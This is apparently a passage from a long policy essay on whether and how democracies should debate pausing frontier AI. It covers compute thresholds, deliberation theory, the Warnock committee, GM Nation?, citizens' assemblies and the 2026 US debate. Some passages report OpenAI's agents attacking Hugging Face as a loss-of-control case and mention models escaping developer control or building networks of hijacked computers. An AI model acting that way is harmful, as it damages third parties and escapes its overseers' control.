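10²⁵ / (5 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $11 million.

Many start-ups can afford that. At 10²⁷ operations, the cost is about $1.1 billion, which only a handful of companies can spend on one model. Fixed costs also favour large companies. If an audit cost $5 million, it would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 million a year, but only 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion.

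These figures are a good argument for raising the threshold and adding a minimum revenue, but a weak one against regulating the largest developers. Amodei's published outline covers only frontier companies, and the federal draft exempts developers with revenue of $50 million or less. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines instead limit the duties of companies that modify someone else's model. As a rule of thumb, such a company takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation.

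The queue could also be short if the rules cover few companies. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If each trained three models a year and an examination took six weeks, two teams could examine all 15 models each year. By ChinaTalk's estimates, a six-week delay would not erase the United States' lead over China.

Some of Amodei's proposals would burden Anthropic more than its smaller competitors. A waiting period slows the companies with the best models and gives others time to catch up, and a company seeking only protection would be unlikely to insist on remaining liable after it had obeyed the rules. But if the bill Sacks describes sets the threshold at 10²⁵, it goes further than the essay suggests, and legislators should judge Anthropic by the bill. Even Sacks wrote in October that some of its ideas "could be reasonable" if Congress limited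 them to true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

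## What makes a public debate a reasoned one?

A public debate is reasoned if people have to give reasons that others can check, and if good reasons can change what the government does. A debate about pausing AI can meet this standard even while experts disagree about the danger, because much of the question is who should bear the risk and who should have to prove what. The government can act before the debate is over, as long as it can reverse what it does.

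### Three accounts of good deliberation

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who died in March 2026, did more than anyone else to revive the idea of deliberation in modern political theory. He began with what people take for granted whenever they seriously try to convince one another. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, listed four such assumptions:

- nobody shuts out a person who could make a relevant contribution
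- everyone has an equal chance to contribute
- people mean what they say
- nobody is under pressure, so only the better reasons lead people to say yes or no

From these assumptions, Habermas derived a test for moral rules: a rule is valid if everyone affected could freely accept its foreseeable consequences for each person's interests. A rule about superintelligence affects nearly everyone alive, so no real debate could come close to passing this test. Critics have long complained that Habermas's ideal ignores differences in power, as NPR's *Acclaimed 20th century philosopher Jürgen Habermas dies at 96* (2026) notes. But he also used the ideal to work out why real debates go wrong. His *Political Communication in Media Society* (2006) blamed media that depend on governments or business interests, and poverty that keeps citizens from answering back. One of his examples was the American press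 around the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which he thought offered no effective alternative to the White House's account.

In *What Deliberative Democracy Means* (2004), the American political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argue that citizens and their representatives owe one another reasons that people looking for fair terms of cooperation could not reasonably reject. This requires less than universal agreement. The public must be able to understand these reasons, so they cannot rest only on revelation, "whether divine or secular in nature". An AI company comes close to relying on secular revelation when it tells the public only that its internal tests show a model to be safe.

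Gutmann and Thompson expect people to go on disagreeing, so they want each side to look for justifications that minimize the disagreement. For example, someone who wants a ten-year pause and someone who wants none could both support a duty to report accidents.

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed standards for judging real discussions. He names five conditions:

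- **Information:** participants have reasonably accurate information that they consider relevant.
- **Balance:** people with other views answer the arguments that each side makes.
- **Diversity:** participants represent the main positions held by the public.
- **Conscientiousness:** participants sincerely weigh the arguments.
- **Equal consideration:** participants judge an argument on its merits, whoever makes it.

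These conditions are less demanding because people can meet them without sharing any moral principles. Fishkin and Luskin (2005) use an earlier version of the list in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*. They treat deliberation as a matter of degree, so one imperfect debate can still be better than another.

Some of these standards conflict in practice. Rethink Priorities' *Deliberation may improve decision making*, a review of the evidence, cites research on 4,488 parliamentary speeches in Germany, Switzerland and the United States. Legislators deliberated best when, among other things, party discipline was weak and they met in secret. Secrecy conflicts with Gutmann and Thompson's call for public reasons, though a committee could negotiate in private and then publish its reasons.

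### A checklist for the AI question

| Condition | How a debate about a pause could fail |
|---|---|
| Accurate information that the public can check | Companies cite their own safety tests but do not let outsiders repeat them |
| Experts who disclose their interests and disagreements | Advisers unanimously reject a pause, and nobody mentions that half of them own shares in AI companies |
| An agenda not set by one side | Officials ask whether a pause should last six months or twelve, leaving out permanent rules and no pause at all |
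| Inclusion of those affected | Engineers and ministers testify, but nobody whose job AI is changing |
| Enough time | Participants receive a 300-page briefing on Friday and vote on Sunday |
| A route from conclusions to decisions | The government thanks the participants for their report and never responds to it |

The public can't repeat most tests of a frontier model, so it has to rely on experts. Gutmann and Thompson think this reliance is justified if experts explain the basis for their conclusions in terms citizens can follow, and if citizens have independent grounds to trust them, such as a good record or rivals who check their work. Secret evidence is acceptable if there is a good reason for the secrecy and others can challenge the evidence later. A company could withhold the details of how a model breaks into computers, but it should let an outside body examine them and say whether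 it agrees with the company.

Many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that make them. Excluding them would make the debate less informed. It is better to require them to disclose their ties, so the public can see which claims most need independent confirmation. A panel should also publish its minority views.

Oregon's health policy in the early 1990s shows how a narrow agenda can hide the main problem. A state commission ranked several hundred treatments to decide which ones Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, would cover. It relied mainly on costs and benefits and ranked capping a tooth far above removing an appendix. After a public outcry, the commission held community meetings and produced a better list.

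But the agenda took the budget as given, and Gutmann and Thompson thought the most serious unfairness was that the state rationed care only for the poor. People at the meetings had to go beyond the agenda to ask for more money, and the poor citizens most affected were largely absent. The legislature eventually increased the budget. A debate limited to the length of an AI pause could similarly leave out a more important question. In his deliberative polls, Fishkin (2018) has an advisory committee with differing views set the agenda, which helps unless all its members overlook the same question.

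Well-funded groups can also influence the agenda from outside the meeting room. Habermas describes how industries warn governments of imminent trouble, such as capital or skilled workers leaving the country. Warnings that regulation will let China win the AI race are one example. They may be correct, but they need as much scrutiny as warnings of extinction.

Deliberation is hard to shorten, since the Cambridge review board needed more than 100 hours for a much narrower question. It also has to end with a vote, because it has no built-in way to reach a decision when people still disagree.

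### The 2023 dispute over the agenda

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell objected to the choice of dangers in the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. The letter had cited "Stochastic Parrots", their 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded, published their reply on 31 March.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote that the pause letter focused on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms AI was already causing. They said companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media were spreading oppressive ideas and polluting public information, and a few people were gaining too much power. They attributed the letter's focus to longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to the distant future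 and that they called dangerous. They also rejected the idea that "our only choice is how fast to run", arguing that companies choose what to build and regulation can change those choices.

Gebru and her co-authors agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions, but they didn't want academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money to make them either. They wanted a say for the people AI already affects, including immigrants facing automated border controls, gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI models.

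*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that Mitchell told Reuters the letter promoted priorities that benefited the Institute's supporters. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the Musk Foundation had given the Institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. Musk had also co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms. Readers had good reason to want to know about these ties, but they do not show whether the letter was right.

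The critics were right that the letter neglected workers and the use of their data. But they went too far in writing that it addressed none of the present harms, because it asked for watermarks on synthetic media, which they also supported. There is also evidence against the idea that one danger distracts people from the other. In survey experiments published in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Legislators have limited time, however, so they could still neglect one of the two.

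A public debate can cover both kinds of harm. Some measures, such as audits, liability and disclosure of training data, help with both. Others do not. For example, a pause on new frontier models would leave existing border controls in place, and better conditions for data workers would not stop an AI agent from escaping. The agenda should therefore set aside time for each kind of harm, and people should be able to support action on one without accepting the other side's view of the future.

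Some harms once considered hypothetical have also occurred since 2023. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell worked when she criticised the letter. The attack harmed the company and was an early case of the loss of control that the letter's supporters feared. The critics' demand that builders answer for what their systems do also applies to this attack.

### When experts disagree about the size of the risk

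AI experts have special authority only over the factual questions in the debate about a pause, such as how likely a model is to escape its developer's control. The debate also involves questions of values, such as how much today's patients should give up to protect future generations. People must also decide whether a company has to show that its model is safe or the government has to show that it is dangerous.

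Habermas distinguishes agreement about facts from agreement about rules. A model may be dangerous even if everyone agrees that it is safe. But if everyone affected freely agrees on how to share a risk, their agreement helps make the arrangement right. A vote therefore can't settle whether a model is safe, and surveying AI researchers isn't enough to decide how to share the risk, because they are only some of the people affected.

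People can often reach a decision without knowing which experts are right. Suppose one group puts the risk of extinction from AI at 20% and another puts it at 1%, and both think a year of safety research would remove a tenth of the risk. A year's delay would then lower the risk by either 2 percentage points or 0.1. If only people now alive count, the delay has to lower it by about 0.75 points, as in the earlier example. A citizen who thinks the more worried group has a probability *w* of being right should support the delay if

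2*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*) > 0.75,

which is true if *w* is above about 34%. The citizen has to judge only whether the worried group has at least a one in three chance of being right. Someone who also counts future generations might use Joe Carlsmith's threshold of about 0.1 points and would support the delay even if that chance were tiny. The disagreement between experts matters a great deal to the first person and hardly at all to the second.

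This calculation leaves out experts who think a delay would increase the risk, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead. It also requires a way to judge *w*. One method is to ask each group for predictions about the next year and check them later. Dario Amodei's September warning about networks of hijacked computers is hard to mark right or wrong, because he said only that agents "could" build them within six to 12 months. If he and his critics each gave a probability, the public could start to compare their records by autumn 2027.

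The two sides of the 2023 dispute were closer on the burden of proof than they seemed. The pause letter, reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), required confidence in a system to be "well justified" and to increase with the size of its potential effects. Gebru and her co-authors also put the onus on companies to make their tools safe. This is reasonable because the companies have the models, the data and the profits. But a very strict standard could lead to the permanent ban that Matthew Barnett feared, so the public has to decide how much proof is enough as well as who must provide it.

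### Doubts about deliberation

People can call for more discussion to prevent a decision. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades asking for more research on whether smoking caused cancer. AI companies gain from delay if they can keep training in the meantime, and opponents of AI gain from it if a pause is already in force. Gutmann and Thompson argue that deliberation, unlike a talk show or an academic seminar, has to end in a decision. The best protection against stalling is to fix the deadline, the voting method and the default before the debate starts, when neither side knows who will benefit from delay.

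Others doubt that ordinary people know enough. Fishkin and Luskin call this the defeatist objection and answer it with evidence that people learn. During a 1999 deliberative poll on whether Australia should become a republic, the share of participants who knew how the proposed president could lose office rose from 16% to 73%. Typical gains are much smaller, at around 10%, and the question about the president had a known answer, unlike many questions about AI. Learning by a small sample also does little for everyone else. In *Fishkin and Luskin reply to Lupia*, they claim only that their polls are relevant to what one might hope for from a public that learned and talked more about the issues.

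A stronger reply is that citizens do not have to estimate the risk from scratch. They can hear experts question one another and see which claims hold up. They can then judge the values at stake, on which machine learning experts have no more authority than anyone else.

The most serious doubt about requiring public debate first is that an emergency may leave no time for it. If a model starts breaking into other companies' systems, officials can't spend a year holding meetings before they act. Gutmann and Thompson accept even secret operations ordered by executives, provided that leaders justify such methods in public at some point. They also think a decision can bind everyone now and still be open to challenge later. Their main example, the Iraq war, shows the limits of this approach, because critics could later show that the government's reasons were wrong but nobody could undo the invasion.

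Provisional action is safest when officials can reverse it. They could stop a training run within hours, publish their reasons within weeks, and let the order lapse after 90 days unless the legislature confirmed it. In 1976, Cambridge similarly halted only the riskier experiments while its residents studied them.

Even a brief pause can do permanent harm if people die waiting for a treatment it delayed, so a provisional pause should cover no more than the danger requires. Letting training continue during the debate is also a provisional decision, and officials should give the public their reasons for either choice.

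## Which institutions can hold such a debate, and what have they produced?

An expert committee, a citizens' assembly or a deliberative poll can hold a reasoned debate about restricting AI. Each has helped a government settle a dispute over another technology, in one case within three months. They have had much less influence when nobody in power had promised to act on the result. Governments, companies and universities have held several deliberations on AI since 2023, but none of the main ones set out to decide whether to pause frontier training.

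### Britain's committee on embryo research

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in July 1978. IVF often leaves spare embryos, and Britain had no law on whether scientists could experiment on them. In July 1982 the government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock.

Six of the committee's 16 members were doctors, and one, Anne McLaren, was a biologist who studied how mammals develop. The rest included lawyers, social workers and a theologian, so most members had no career in the research they were judging. The committee took evidence from about 300 experts and organisations and read 695 letters and submissions from the public (Cavaliere, 2017, *A 14-day limit for bioethics*). It never published this evidence or explained how it had used it.

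In the Department of Health and Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), the committee's members wrote that they had all changed their views to some extent as they worked through the evidence. They had begun with very different feelings about embryos. They declined to say when life begins, because they thought any answer would mix facts with moral judgments. Instead they asked how people should treat an embryo, which they could answer while still disagreeing about what an embryo is.

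A majority of the committee recommended allowing research under licence for up to 14 days after fertilisation. Medical bodies had suggested limits of up to 17 days, and a limit based on the nervous system would have allowed 22 or 23 days. The primitive streak, the first recognisable feature of the embryo proper, appears at about day 15, after which the embryo can no longer split into identical twins. The committee admitted that no biological stage was decisive, but it wanted a precise rule to reassure the public. Three members opposed all embryo research, and the committee printed their dissent.

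Both sides called the 14-day limit arbitrary, since an embryo changes little between day 13 and day 15. Cavaliere replies that the committee wanted a compromise that people with opposing values could accept, not the most consistent moral theory. Legislators can give the same answer to critics who call a compute threshold arbitrary.

The limit also cost scientists very little. Until 2016 they could keep embryos alive in the laboratory for only about seven days. A limit on AI training would start to bind much sooner. If the largest training runs grew 2.5-fold a year, like the computing power in the overhang example, they would reach a threshold set ten times above today's level after

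ln 10 / ln 2.5 ≈ 2.5 years.

An American ethics board had already proposed a 14-day limit in 1979, according to *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*, but Congress never wrote it into law. Warnock's committee thought its most urgent recommendation was a licensing authority with inspectors, many lay members and a lay chair, because its other proposals would have no practical effect without one.

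### Six years of voluntary licensing

Parliament received the report badly. The government had allowed time for public debate until the end of 1984, according to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament, and most who spoke in both houses that autumn opposed embryo research. In February 1985 the Commons voted 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to make it a crime to possess a human embryo except to transfer it to a patient, as the Progress Educational Trust's *How did we get here* describes. Opponents used up the bill's time, so it never became law.

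Scientists and doctors set up their own regulator while they waited for a statute. The Medical Research Council, which funds research, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists founded the Voluntary Licensing Authority in March 1985. It licensed both infertility treatment and research (AIM25 archive catalogue). Dame Mary Donaldson, a former Lord Mayor of London, chaired it (Hansard, 1985). It cost only £82,000 in its first year (Hansard, 1986).

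Fear of a ban was part of the motive. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) quotes a Medical Research Council memo, written after the Lords debate, that describes the health secretary as worried about pressure for a moratorium and likely to ask urgently for self-regulation. The authority had no legal power, but researchers knew that one scandal could bring Powell's bill back. Voluntary rules for AI companies would be more reliable if the companies faced a similar threat.

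The UK government's 1987 plans for a law on embryo research offered MPs a choice between licensing it and banning it, The Scientist reported in *UK embryo research law is now in embryo*. In April 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research. One reason was new evidence from a London team, which five days before the vote announced the first pregnancies from embryos tested for the risk of a genetic disease. Another was a campaign by scientists whose own work was at stake, who had stressed such tests because the idea was popular. In a 1985 poll, support for embryo research rose from 32% to 51% when the question mentioned eliminating genetic diseases.

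The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act received royal assent on 1 November 1990, and the new regulator took over in 1991. *The embryo as moral work object* describes the regulator's creation as crucial to the act's passage, because it made scientists answerable to the public. The process took more than eight years, and the committee deliberated for less than two of them.

### GM Nation?

In 2003 the British government had to decide whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. It commissioned a scientific review, an economic review and a public debate called "GM Nation?", whose public phase ran for only six weeks, from 3 June to 18 July. The organisers had obtained more time and a doubling of the budget, to £500,000. One of them said in an Open University programme that neither concession "was won easily".

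Attendance was high for so short a debate. Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* estimates that there were 400 to 700 local meetings as well as six large regional ones, and people returned about 37,000 feedback forms. The report of 24 September found that the public was uneasy about GM crops and that few people wanted them grown commercially soon. It also found that people's attitudes hardened as they became more involved, according to Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003).

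However, the participants had chosen themselves. Suppose 20% of a population strongly oppose a technology and are five times as likely as everyone else to fill in a form. Their share of the forms will be

(0.2 × 5) / (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 56%.

In GM Nation?, just over half of the people in the open debate never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. The organisers also set up ten discussion groups of people who had not been involved in the issue, and each group met twice, two weeks apart. These participants were less certain. They came to see more medical benefits and more risks, and they wanted to delay GM crops rather than abandon them. According to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004), independent evaluators studied the exercise for a year and concluded that it had exaggerated the strength of anti-GM feeling.

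The timetable did just as much damage. The scientific review appeared on 21 July, three days after the public phase ended, and the results of the government's farm trials came out only in October. In *Conduct of the GM public debate* (TSO, 2003), a Commons committee blamed the government for an "absurdly tight deadline" and too little money. Michael Meacher, environment minister until that June, suspected that his former colleagues did not want many people to take part.

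*Science policy and society* (Gaskell, 2004) records that the official aim was to inform the government's decision, but nobody had agreed how. In March 2004 ministers approved one variety of GM maize with conditions. Its developer gave up the project three weeks later because the conditions made it uneconomic. An open online consultation on pausing AI would probably repeat most of these mistakes, because the people most likely to respond would be campaigners and employees of AI companies.

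### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly avoids much of this self-selection because the organisers choose whom to invite. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* divides the work into what happens before, during and after the meetings. A typical assembly has these steps:

1. The organisers send invitations to randomly chosen addresses. A computer then draws a group from the people who accept, so that its mix of ages, incomes and regions matches the population's.
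2. An advisory board of people with opposing views approves the briefing material.
3. Experts and campaigners explain their positions, and members question them, usually over several weekends.
4. Members discuss the evidence at small tables, where trained facilitators keep a few people from dominating.
5. Members draft recommendations and vote on them, often in secret. The commissioning body then replies.

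Climate Assembly UK sent letters to 30,000 households, and about 1,750 people volunteered for 110 places. With a response rate of roughly 6%, people with time and interest are still more likely to take part, so the organisers also selected members to match the public's level of concern about climate change. An assembly on AI could use a survey to match its members to the public's views of AI.

### How a deliberative poll works

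A deliberative poll is better at measuring how people change their minds. Researchers survey a random sample and then invite some or all of its members to deliberate. Participants read balanced material, discuss it in small moderated groups and question a panel of competing experts. At the end they answer the survey again in private, and they don't have to agree on a recommendation.

A control group answers both surveys without deliberating. If support for a pause rises from 40% to 52% among participants and from 40% to 44% in the control group, the best estimate of the effect of deliberation is

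(52 − 40) − (44 − 40) = 8 percentage points.

The other four points probably come from events that affected everyone, such as news of an accident.

A narrow vote in a small assembly is also weak evidence of what the whole country would think. For a random sample of 100 evenly divided people, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, compared with about three for 1,000 people. But unlike a poll, an assembly can write detailed rules. A legislature could use a poll to ask whether training should stop, and an assembly to work out what should end the pause.

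### What deliberations on AI have found

The Belgian government held a citizens' panel on AI during its presidency of the Council of the EU. Sixty residents chosen by lot met in Brussels over three weekends between February and April 2024 to discuss what they wanted from AI in Europe. They handed their recommendations to ministers, who meant to use them to plan the EU's priorities for the next five years. But the European Parliament had passed the AI Act on 13 March, while the panel was still meeting, so its members could not influence Europe's main AI law.

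Meta, which owns Facebook, has paid for larger exercises run by Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part in a deliberative poll on chatbots. By the end, majorities in all four countries accepted chatbots that resemble people or remember past conversations, as long as users know. Meta held another forum in five other countries in 2024, and in 2025 it joined companies including Oracle and PayPal in a forum on AI agents. The method is good, but the companies chose questions about how their products should behave, and nothing obliged them to follow the answers.

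Taiwan's government has come closest to acting on such a debate. In early 2024 its digital ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers and invited 447 people to deliberate online about false information, including ads in which fraudsters used AI to impersonate celebrities. Participants supported making platforms verify advertisers' identities and share liability for losses. That July, parliament passed an anti-fraud law that imposed similar duties. The ministry already wanted action, which made the recommendations easier to adopt.

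In Ireland, a platform for patient groups, scientists and industry organised a jury of 24 people, who met from September to December 2024 to discuss AI in health care. The jury called for strong legislation while describing AI as "a defining opportunity for Ireland", according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). In November 2025, EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and partners including the University of Geneva assembled 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) combines the residents' 20 proposals with a survey of 734 people.

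| Deliberation | Participants | Organiser or sponsor | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford and Meta, 2023 | 1,545 | Meta | Chatbots | Advice to the company |
| Belgium, 2024 | 60 | Government | AI in Europe | Report to ministers |
| Taiwan, 2024 | 447 | Government | Online fraud and false information | Anti-fraud law |
| Ireland, 2024 | 24 | Health platform | AI in health care | Call for strong regulation |
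| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 | University | AI's role in society | 20 proposals |

None of these groups met to decide about a pause, and no government appears to have put that question to a group chosen by lot. Their results give a small hint of how such a group might answer, since participants tended to want conditions and supervision and seldom rejected AI outright. But most were discussing products already in use, and they might answer very differently about a system that could escape human control.

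### Proposals for an assembly on the pace of AI

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, proposes an assembly on this subject. She wants its members to represent humanity's diversity and to be independent of both AI companies and national governments. The Global Assembly of 2021 is a precedent. It drew 100 people by lot from around the world and presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, but had little visible effect on the negotiations. Independence from governments would make an assembly on AI more credible, but some government would still have to adopt and enforce its answer.

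A narrower plan would solve that problem through federal contracts. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) suggests a council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would choose three "constitutions", documents setting out how an AI model should behave, and companies would have to adopt one of them to win federal contracts. Companies could refuse, but they would lose access to valuable contracts. The council could not stop an AI training run this way. It would also need advisers from outside government and industry, because experts from both would prepare the material used to teach its members.

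Elsewhere, politicians and others are still asking for assemblies. Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics* reported that an Irish parliamentary committee had recommended one. The committee had to repeat the recommendation in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In spring 2026, 99 people from interested organisations and other groups met for a day in Edinburgh and also backed a citizens' assembly on AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants to make citizen deliberation part of international AI governance.

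### Independent technical advice

An assembly on frontier AI could not rely on companies for all its facts. The best starting point for a briefing is the International AI Safety Report. About 100 experts write it, with Yoshua Bengio as chair, and some 30 countries nominate members of its advisory panel. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two short updates in late 2025 because models were changing too fast for a yearly report. The report summarises evidence and disagreements but does not recommend policies, which makes it easier for people on both sides to accept.

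The UK AI Security Institute can supply newer evidence because it tests models itself, sometimes before their release. But it has no legal right to examine models, so it depends on agreements with companies, and a company that disliked its findings could stop cooperating. Parliament could solve this by giving the institute a right of access. It could also let an assembly ask the institute for specific tests.

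Between 1974 and 1995, the US Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on questions like these. It produced about 750 studies and cost roughly $20 million a year towards the end. Its board had six members from each party, and its reports set out options without choosing between them. Although the balanced board made its work credible, a new Republican majority closed the office in 1995 to save money. Some Republicans had also resented its sceptical studies of missile defence. The Government Accountability Office has done some of this work since, and expanded its technology team in 2019.

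### Hearings and whistleblowers

Unlike citizens' assemblies, legislative committees can compel witnesses to appear, demand documents and punish lies. Their hearings also create a record that an assembly could use to ask witnesses why their positions changed. For example, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. Two years later, he told another committee that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous".

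Hearings are much worse for deliberation. Members of Congress usually have about five minutes each for questions, many use their questions to make speeches, and party leaders influence the choice of witnesses. In autumn 2023 the Senate held longer meetings on AI with executives, researchers and unions, but in private. A useful compromise would be for a committee to collect evidence under oath and pass it to an assembly with time to discuss it.

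Some of the most important evidence may be known only to employees. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped this practice after reporters exposed it. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff raise safety concerns publicly if no adequate confidential process existed.

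California's SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers who can deal with it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer outside that group who discovered a danger by accident would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and building a dangerous model may be legal. EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but it has a similar gap.

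A law on deliberation could close the gap for the assembly's deliberations by allowing any employee or contractor to give evidence to its technical advisers in confidence, even if no one had broken a law. The advisers would need to check any claims with the company before members relied on them, since whoever makes them could be mistaken.

### Does deliberation change minds and policy?

Participants usually learn something, although the typical gains in Fishkin and Luskin's polls were modest. The evidence on other benefits is weaker. Rowe et al. (2008), who helped evaluate GM Nation?, found in *Analysis of a normative framework* that organisers rarely evaluate public engagement and that the evidence is generally poor when they do. Deliberative polls provide better evidence than most methods because they can use control groups. In a 2019 poll of 523 American voters, Republicans and Democrats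 moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals.

South Korea has used citizen deliberation on a question much like a pause. In 2017 President Moon Jae-in, who had promised to cancel two partly built nuclear reactors, suspended construction for about three months while citizens deliberated. Researchers surveyed some 20,000 people and then selected 500, of whom 471 completed a month of study and a final three-day meeting. In the first survey, 37% wanted to finish the reactors, 28% wanted to stop and the rest were undecided. At the end, 59.5% of the participants wanted to finish them and 40.5% did not. Moon accepted the result, and construction resumed.

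Both sides gained support as people made up their minds, so the deliberation did not just push everyone towards one answer. The president also accepted a result he had campaigned against, which is unusually strong evidence that the process mattered. But a state-owned company was building the reactors, and engineers understood the technology well. A country with several private AI developers would need a law to stop them while citizens deliberated.

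Ireland's citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a referendum in May 2018. France followed its citizens' climate convention less faithfully. President Macron promised to forward nearly all of its 149 proposals unchanged, but ministers and parliament weakened or dropped many of them. The convention's members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

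In 2020 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, found data on how authorities had responded to 55 deliberations. In about three quarters of these cases, authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations. This figure is probably too optimistic for AI, because many of the cases concerned local planning and governments have little reason to record that they ignored recommendations.

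Ireland and South Korea each had a decision-maker ready to act, and both asked a question with a fairly clear answer. France gave its members a broad task and depended on a promise that the president could not keep alone. So deliberation can change policy, but mostly when a government has committed to a procedure before it knows the result.

### A possible timetable

A legislature could organise a national deliberation on AI restrictions in about a year. Participants in a deliberative poll would consider whether to pause, and members of an assembly would consider the terms.

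| Months | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Legislators set the questions and the budget, and schedule their own vote |
| 2–3 | Organisers recruit participants, and an advisory board prepares the briefing |
| 4–5 | 500 people take part in a deliberative poll on whether to pause frontier training |
| 4–8 | 150 people meet for six or seven weekends to draft exit conditions and permanent rules |
| 9 | The assembly votes and publishes its report, including minority views |
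| 10–11 | The government replies to every recommendation |
| 12 | Legislators vote |

The poll comes first because its question is simpler and more urgent. If participants support a pause, legislators could order a temporary one while the assembly finishes its work. If they reject it, the assembly could concentrate on permanent rules. The organisers should finish the scientific briefing before anyone meets, which the organisers of GM Nation? did not do, and update it if a major model or incident changes the facts.

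Earlier cases give an idea of the cost:

| Case | Participants | Approximate cost | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Assembly UK, 2020 | 108 | £520,000 | £4,800 |
| French climate convention, 2019–20 | 150 | €5.4 million | €36,000 |
| South Korean reactors, 2017 | 471 | 4.6 billion won ($4 million) | $8,600 |

An assembly of 150 people would cost about £720,000 (roughly $900,000) at the British rate and about $6 million at the French rate. A poll on the Korean scale would add about $4 million, bringing the total to between $5 million and $10 million, or perhaps a third more after inflation. Experts thought OpenAI had spent a similar amount on computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

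Online meetings could reduce travel costs but are not necessarily cheap. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a €1 million trial in which two English councils are testing digital tools for deliberation. In the first part, more than 1,200 Camden residents answered a question about social care, and 41 then took part in three online sessions. The discussions were audio-only, and several participants would have preferred to see one another. For a question as divisive as an AI pause, meeting in person at least once would probably be worth the extra money.

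AI models could improve a lot during the year of deliberation, so the assembly should tie its recommendations to what models can do rather than to particular products. Legislators could also pay members to stay available for another year, so that the assembly could meet again within weeks if a new model made its advice outdated.

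## Does the debate of 2026 meet those conditions?

The American debate of 2026 partly meets four of the six conditions on the checklist and fails the other two. Independent evaluators publish some evidence, official records name many of the large donors, members of Congress have put a pause on the agenda, and Congress could turn a conclusion into law. But no representative group of the people affected has considered whether to pause, and nobody has set aside time for one to do so while AI keeps improving.

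### What can the public check?

Most of what the public knows about frontier models and their dangers comes from the companies that build them, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out. Anthropic's reports on its models are hundreds of pages long, but Dario Amodei admitted in his September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) took this as a concession that a long report can still be incomplete.

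METR has since produced the most detailed independent evidence. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff examined Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they concluded the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). They attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to using AI in research, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. They gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

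Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons may be sincere, but only the second is about safety, and readers can't tell which one explains a particular redaction.

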